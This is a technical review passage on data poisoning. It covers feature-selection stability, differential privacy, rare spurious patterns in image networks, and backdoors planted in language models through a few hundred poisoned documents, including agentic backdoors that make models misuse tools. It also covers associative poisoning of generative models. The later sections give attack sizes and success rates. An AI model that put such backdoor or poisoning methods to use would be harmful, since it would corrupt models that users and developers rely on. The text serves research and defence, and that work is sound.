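When features are selected by voting across subsamples, the single-feature attack would need about 6,000 poisoned rows in the full dataset, compared with about 114 for a single LASSO fit to all of it. The strongest chance correlation in the full dataset shrinks to about 5 in each subsample, so the attacker must get about 60 poisoned rows into a typical subsample for the feature to get half of the votes. Voting loses as much statistical power as using a single random subsample.

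Voting across subsamples can fail when features are correlated. If two relevant genes are nearly identical, half of the subsamples may select one and half the other. The two supports then tie, and without a lead the estimated distance falls to zero, even if nobody has tampered with the data. Counting votes for each feature separately does not solve the problem, because each gene gets only half of the votes. An irrelevant feature that the attacker gets selected in 60 per cent of the subsamples would rank above both.

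*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) recommends reporting several models when features are highly correlated. In its example, X₁ and X₂ can replace each other, and so can X₃ and X₄. Putting all four in one model would be redundant, so the analyst would report the four models that take one feature from each pair, and say which features are substitutes. If an attacker got a correlated gene selected in place of the relevant one, such a report could show that the data barely distinguish the two. It would still name the attacker's gene, which may be all that a drug company wants.

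### Differentially private selection

Smith and Thakurta developed these methods to protect privacy. A randomised algorithm M is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one added or removed row, and any set of outcomes O,

Pr[M(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) is in O] + δ

If one row hardly changes the probability of any result, a few poisoned rows cannot change it much either. Applying the inequality k times gives a factor of e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, ten rows can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e, or about 2.7, plus about 16δ, which is negligible when δ is tiny. If the company's factor would appear on the list 1 per cent of the time without poison, ten fabricated patients could raise that to at most about 2.7 per cent, whatever readings the company invented within the permitted range.

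The protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds rows. With 65 rows the factor is 665, so the bound no longer rules out anything. The bound is also relative to what the algorithm does on clean data, so it does not help if the algorithm already selects irrelevant features often.

One differentially private algorithm adds random noise of typical size 1/ε to a lower bound on the distance to instability. If the result exceeds log(1/δ)/ε, it publishes the list of selected features, and otherwise it publishes nothing. At ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a million, the threshold is 138 rows. The original worked example is at most 11 rows from instability, so the algorithm would publish a list less than once in 500,000 attempts. Publishing nothing is reasonable for a study whose findings 12 patients can change.

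The other way uses the vote. To guarantee the same level of privacy, Smith and Thakurta set q to ε/(32 log(1/δ)), which is about 1 in 4,400. Subsamples of 1,000 rows would then require a dataset of about 4.4 million rows. The factor of 4,400 does not depend on the number of features or possible supports, which was an advance on earlier methods, but a genetic study with a few hundred patients has far too few rows to use it.

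Later methods are more practical. The 2023 paper on private linear regression proposes DPKendall, which selects features by Kendall's rank correlation. Kendall's method compares every pair of rows and counts how often the row with the higher feature value also has the higher label. Because only the order matters, an extreme value has limited influence. With 1,000 rows, one added row can change the correlation by at most 0.002, about a tenth of its standard deviation for an irrelevant feature, but twelve ordinary-looking rows can still move the correlation by about one standard deviation.

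*Feature Selection from Differentially Private Correlations* (2024) also uses a simple method, ranking features by their correlation with the label. On various datasets with many features, it was at least as accurate as an earlier two-stage method, which was much less stable when few features were relevant. But like any test of one feature at a time, it favours irrelevant genes that are correlated with relevant ones.

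These accuracy results are for ε between 1 and 10. At ε = 1, the privacy guarantee allows ten added rows to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 22,000, and at ε = 10, it allows a single row to do the same. A method may resist poisoning better than this worst-case bound implies, but in that range the guarantee provides almost no assurance against ten fabricated patients in a study.

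## Neural networks and generative models

An analyst cannot determine a neural network's support, the set of features it depends on, by checking which weights are non-zero. The network passes its inputs through several layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear function, so one pixel of an image can affect the output along thousands of paths. Almost every weight on those paths is non-zero, whether or not the pixel matters. If a pixel is black in every training image, training may never fit its weights to the data, leaving them close to their random starting values.

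To test whether a model depends on a feature, the analyst has to change the feature and watch the output. The effect can be large for one image and zero for another, so the analyst has to repeat the test on many images and summarise the results.

### Marking a few images of one class

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, ran an early controlled test of this kind. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, which have 50,000 or 60,000 training images each. They picked a target class, such as the digit zero, and added a fixed pattern to between 1 and 5,000 of its training images, or up to 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They didn't change the labels, so all the labels were still correct. Three of the patterns were small shapes, three were random noise spread over the whole image at different strengths, and one resembled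 the digit one.

To measure how much a network relied on the pattern, they defined a spurious score. Let f(x) be the probability that the network assigns to the target class for a test image x, and let x′ be the same image with the pattern added. The spurious score is the share of test images for which

f(x′) − f(x) > ε

They set ε to one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for these collections.

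For the strongest noise pattern, the score was significantly higher with three marked images than with none in all six combinations of dataset and target class. Networks generally learned the noise patterns more easily than the small shapes. They also learned patterns in CIFAR-10, even though training randomly shifted the images and the patterns with them.

Clean accuracy barely changed across the networks trained on MNIST (97.6 to 98.3 per cent) and CIFAR-10 (87.6 to 89.3 per cent), but varied more on Fashion-MNIST (85.9 to 90.3 per cent). Yang and colleagues then added the pattern to every test image outside the target class. Accuracy on these images began to fall further once training included about 10 to 100 marked images. The score changes with fewer marked images because the probability of the target class can rise from 0.01 to 0.15 without changing the network's predicted class.

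Strong patterns lowered accuracy even for networks trained without them, so a high score alone is not evidence of poisoning. The analyst needs an unpoisoned network for comparison, which defenders rarely have in practice.

The researchers also tested natural features, using NICO++, a collection of photographs labelled by both object and setting, such as autumn or water. In each trial, they removed every training image with a particular setting, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. Autumn, for instance, might appear only with aeroplanes. They then counted how often the network misclassified other objects photographed in autumn as aeroplanes. Ten such training images significantly increased these errors in five of nine trials. This is weaker than the result for artificial patterns, but the ten images were ordinary photographs with correct labels, so a filter would have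 no basis for rejecting them.

### Why so few examples are enough

Yang and colleagues explain these results with a linear regression that has genuine features and one spurious feature. In their analysis, the spurious feature's effect rises sharply as soon as the share of marked examples is above zero, provided the pattern is large compared with the feature's ordinary variation.

A simplified calculation of our own shows why. Suppose n training examples include k marked ones, all with the label 1. The extra feature has a standard deviation of s in ordinary examples, and the mark adds a to it. Without using this feature, the model's predictions for the marked examples are too low by r on average. With a ridge penalty of strength λ, adding the mark to a new example then raises the model's output by about

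r × ka² / (ns² + ka² + λ)

when marked examples are rare. If there is no penalty and a is 100 times s, the fraction is k/(6 + k) for 60,000 examples.

| Marked examples out of 60,000 | Effect as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 100 | 94% |

The curve is steep but has no jump unless s is zero. When s is zero, the feature never varies in clean data, and a single marked example produces the full effect.

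The formula also suggests two remedies. One is to add random noise to the training inputs, which increases s. In the example, noise a tenth the size of the mark would cut the effect of ten marked images from 63 per cent of its maximum to 1.6 per cent. The other is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step and acts much like the penalty λ.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, both remedies, at a suitable strength, lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on images with the pattern while reducing clean accuracy only slightly. Neither removed the dependence completely. Gradient clipping, which limits how far a single training step can move the weights, helped only when it also reduced accuracy. Two methods for deleting the influence of chosen training examples after training were also ineffective. Differential privacy would provably prevent a network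 from learning such a rare pattern, but the noise it requires during training can greatly reduce accuracy.

### Poison share and regularisation

Granziol and Flynn study a similar linear model, but their attacker also changes labels. The clean features are independent noise with a variance of 1, and the labels are −1 for half of the examples and 1 for the rest, with no connection to the features. The attacker takes a share p of the examples, all labelled −1, adds a fixed pattern of length a and changes their labels to 1. Without a penalty, the average output for a new example with the pattern should be

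pa² / (1 + pa²)

This is the same curve as in the previous calculation, with s = 1 and r = 1. The published formula is twice as large. That cannot be right, because a strong enough pattern would then produce an output close to 2, even though every training example with the pattern has the label 1. The proof treats the original labels as balanced, but the attacker poisons only one class.

The attack succeeds if the output for a new example with the pattern is positive, which would happen half the time by chance. Suppose the pattern is three standard deviations long and there are 13 features for every 1,000 examples, as in MNIST. The corrected formula then gives a success rate of 53 per cent when the attacker poisons 0.1 per cent of the data, 76 per cent at 1 per cent and 94 per cent at 3 per cent.

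In their experiment with a single trigger pixel, Granziol and Flynn also predicted that the pixel would reduce the mean squared error on the training set by 0.850429. The measured reduction was 0.850399. Because the least-squares formula they used is exact, the match mainly confirms that they did the calculation correctly.

The test with a square of four poisoned pixels is more informative about how to measure dependence. The four pixels always appeared together in training, so the model divided the weight equally among them. The table shows how often the model switched to the attacker's class when only some of the pixels were present.

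| Poisoned pixels present | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4% |
| One | 13% |
| Two | 48% |
| Three | 88% |
| All four | 98% |

An analyst who changed one pixel at a time would therefore greatly underestimate how much the model relies on the square. A larger image has far too many groups of pixels to test them all.

The researchers then trained deep networks on CIFAR-10 with different shares of poisoned images and two learning rates, which set the size of each training step.

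| Share poisoned | Clean accuracy, rate 0.01 | Attack success, rate 0.01 | Clean accuracy, rate 0.03 | Attack success, rate 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 84.9% | 2.4% | 88.9% | 77.2% |
| 0.3% | 84.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| 1% | 84.1% | 90.2% | 89.4% | 95.4% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 97.9% | 88.7% | 98.6% |
| 30% | 82.1% | 98.9% | 86.7% | 99.3% |

As the share of poisoned data grows, attack success rises quickly and then levels off, as in the linear model. But at the lower learning rate, tripling the share from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent multiplies success by about 30, whereas the linear model predicts a roughly proportional rise for small shares. The linear model also leaves out the learning rate, which determines whether the attack succeeds at a share of 0.1 per cent. The test for poison based on the curvature of the loss does badly at low shares. On CIFAR, as the share fell, the warning sign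 disappeared well before the attack stopped working.

Granziol and Flynn found that stronger regularisation tended to help the attacker, while Yang and colleagues found that weight decay reduced the spurious score. One reason is that they measure success differently. Yang and colleagues' score is based on how much the pattern changes the output, and a penalty shrinks that change. Granziol and Flynn count only whether the output is positive, and the penalty also shrinks the random contributions of the other features, which could have made the output negative. In the example with 1 per cent poison, adding an extremely strong penalty raises attack success from 76 to 78 per cent, even though the output shrinks almost to zero.

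The two studies also differ in their data. A ridge penalty most strongly shrinks the weights on features with a small sum of squares. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the rare pattern has a small sum of squares and the genuine features do not, so weight decay mainly suppresses the pattern. In Granziol and Flynn's theory, the clean data vary equally in every direction and contain no genuine signal to compete with the poison.

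### From marked images to backdoors

Yang and colleagues' marks resemble backdoor triggers, but their labels were all correct, whereas a backdoor attacker usually adds false ones. This affects the quantity r in the formula. If a marked picture of a zero is labelled "zero", the digit itself already leads the model to that label, so r is small and the mark can do little to improve the fit. If a marked picture of a seven is labelled "zero", the digit leads the model away from the label, so r is large and the model needs the mark to fit it. Networks that learn a mark from one to three correctly labelled images therefore do so even though the mark barely helps them fit the labels.

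*Homeopathic Learning* reports an experiment on handwritten digits that agrees with its ridge regression example. A network trained only on poisoned digits learned the behaviour but showed it with or without the trigger. Adding clean digits to the training data limited the behaviour to inputs with the trigger. The attack still required a minimum number of poisoned digits, however much clean data was added.

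### Poisoned documents in language models

Language models learn to predict the next piece of text from billions of documents, many of them from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the documents, which would be impractical for the largest models.

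Researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

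Fine-tuning gave similar results. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still mostly determined whether the attack worked. The models behaved normally without the trigger and usually ignored similar phrases, and their scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed.

The linear formula partly explains the finding about 250 documents. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, s is zero and the number of clean examples drops out of the formula, as long as λ does not grow with the dataset. The finding may therefore not apply to an attacker who wants a model to depend on a common but irrelevant word, which does occur in clean text.

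*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers another explanation, based on a single artificial neuron with a quadratic response. In a model that cannot learn new features, the required trigger strength is proportional to one over the square root of the poison share, as in Granziol and Flynn's formula. If the neuron can learn features, the required strength is proportional to one over the fourth root of that share. With a fixed number of poisoned examples and 20 times as much clean data, the trigger would then have to be 2.1 times as strong, instead of 4.5 times. Adding clean data still weakens the attack, but much less, so the theory explains only part of what Souly and colleagues observed.

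The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour and the training method. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, using a backdoor meant to make the model misuse software tools. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 reached the study's threshold of 90 per cent success, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data. Success became common only from about 1,000. The backdoor was also no longer hidden when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

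In Souly and colleagues' experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but they did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied models that carry out tasks on a computer. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the initial training text, and the backdoor survived clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, between 10 and 93 per cent of prompts, depending on the trigger, produced at least one harmful response in 32 attempts. Poisoned and unpoisoned models scored almost the same on ordinary tasks.

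Attacks succeeded more often on larger models in every configuration that Hu and colleagues tested, but Yang and colleagues found that larger image networks did not always learn spurious patterns more easily. Lowering the share of poisoned data also had a large effect on the language models. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough to make models produce gibberish, the backdoor worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, but it suggests that 250 documents are not enough to implant every behaviour.

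### Linking two features in a generative model

A generative model produces new data, such as pictures of faces, that resemble its training data. It may have no label to predict, so an attacker can instead try to make two unrelated features appear together in its output. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) call this associative poisoning in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*.

Suppose each training image has only feature A, only feature B, both, or neither. The attacker changes the share of images in each of these four groups by the same amount, ε.

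| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | +ε | −ε |
| With A | −ε | +ε |

The changes in each row and column cancel out, so A and B are each exactly as common as before. If A and B were independent, they now have a correlation of

ε / √(u(1 − u)v(1 − v))

where u and v are the shares of images with A and with B. Anyone who checks only how often each feature occurs will find nothing wrong.

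This attack needs far more poisoned data than a backdoor attack. If each feature is present in half of the images, producing a correlation of 0.2 requires an ε of 0.05, which means replacing 10 per cent of the dataset. Both features vary throughout the clean data, so the remaining clean images all weaken the false association.

Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on photographs of faces and food, using two types of generator: a GAN, which is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones, and a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. They trained ten clean and ten poisoned generators for each combination and used separate classifiers to detect the features in the generated images.

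| Pair of features | Generator | Correlation, clean | Correlation, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth and lipstick | GAN | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| High cheekbones and male | GAN | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Open mouth and lipstick | Diffusion | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| High cheekbones and male | Diffusion | −0.06 | 0.16 |
| Vanilla extract and baking soda | GAN | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Olive oil and eggs | GAN | −0.14 | −0.12 |

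All six changes were statistically significant, but some of the attacks were very large. In the attack linking cheekbones and sex, the researchers replaced 58 per cent of the training images, which by our calculation raised the correlation between the two in the training data to about 0.94. The generators reproduced less than half of that correlation. In a separate test with open mouths and lipstick, the effect became significant once the attacker controlled more than about 10 per cent of the data.

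The evidence that the attack is hard to notice is weaker. The proof covers only the frequency of each feature in the training data. Mohus and colleagues found no significant difference in the generated images, but the frequency of high cheekbones ranged from 6 to 51 per cent across the 20 clean and poisoned GANs. With so much variation between runs, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The poisoned GANs also produced faces of significantly lower quality by a standard measure, although the poisoned diffusion models did not.

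Associative poisoning could also make a model trained on the generated data depend on an irrelevant feature. If a hospital trained a diagnostic model on generated scans in which a disease was falsely associated with the patient's sex, the model could learn to use sex as evidence of the disease. Mohus and colleagues mention a similar risk but did not train any such model.

One suggested defence is to measure the association between every pair of labelled features, flag the strongest, and change the data to make the flagged pairs independent. However, many strong associations are genuine, and removing them would damage the data. The attacker can also choose a feature that nobody has labelled. A small trusted dataset would help tell false associations from genuine ones, but only for features the analyst thinks to measure.
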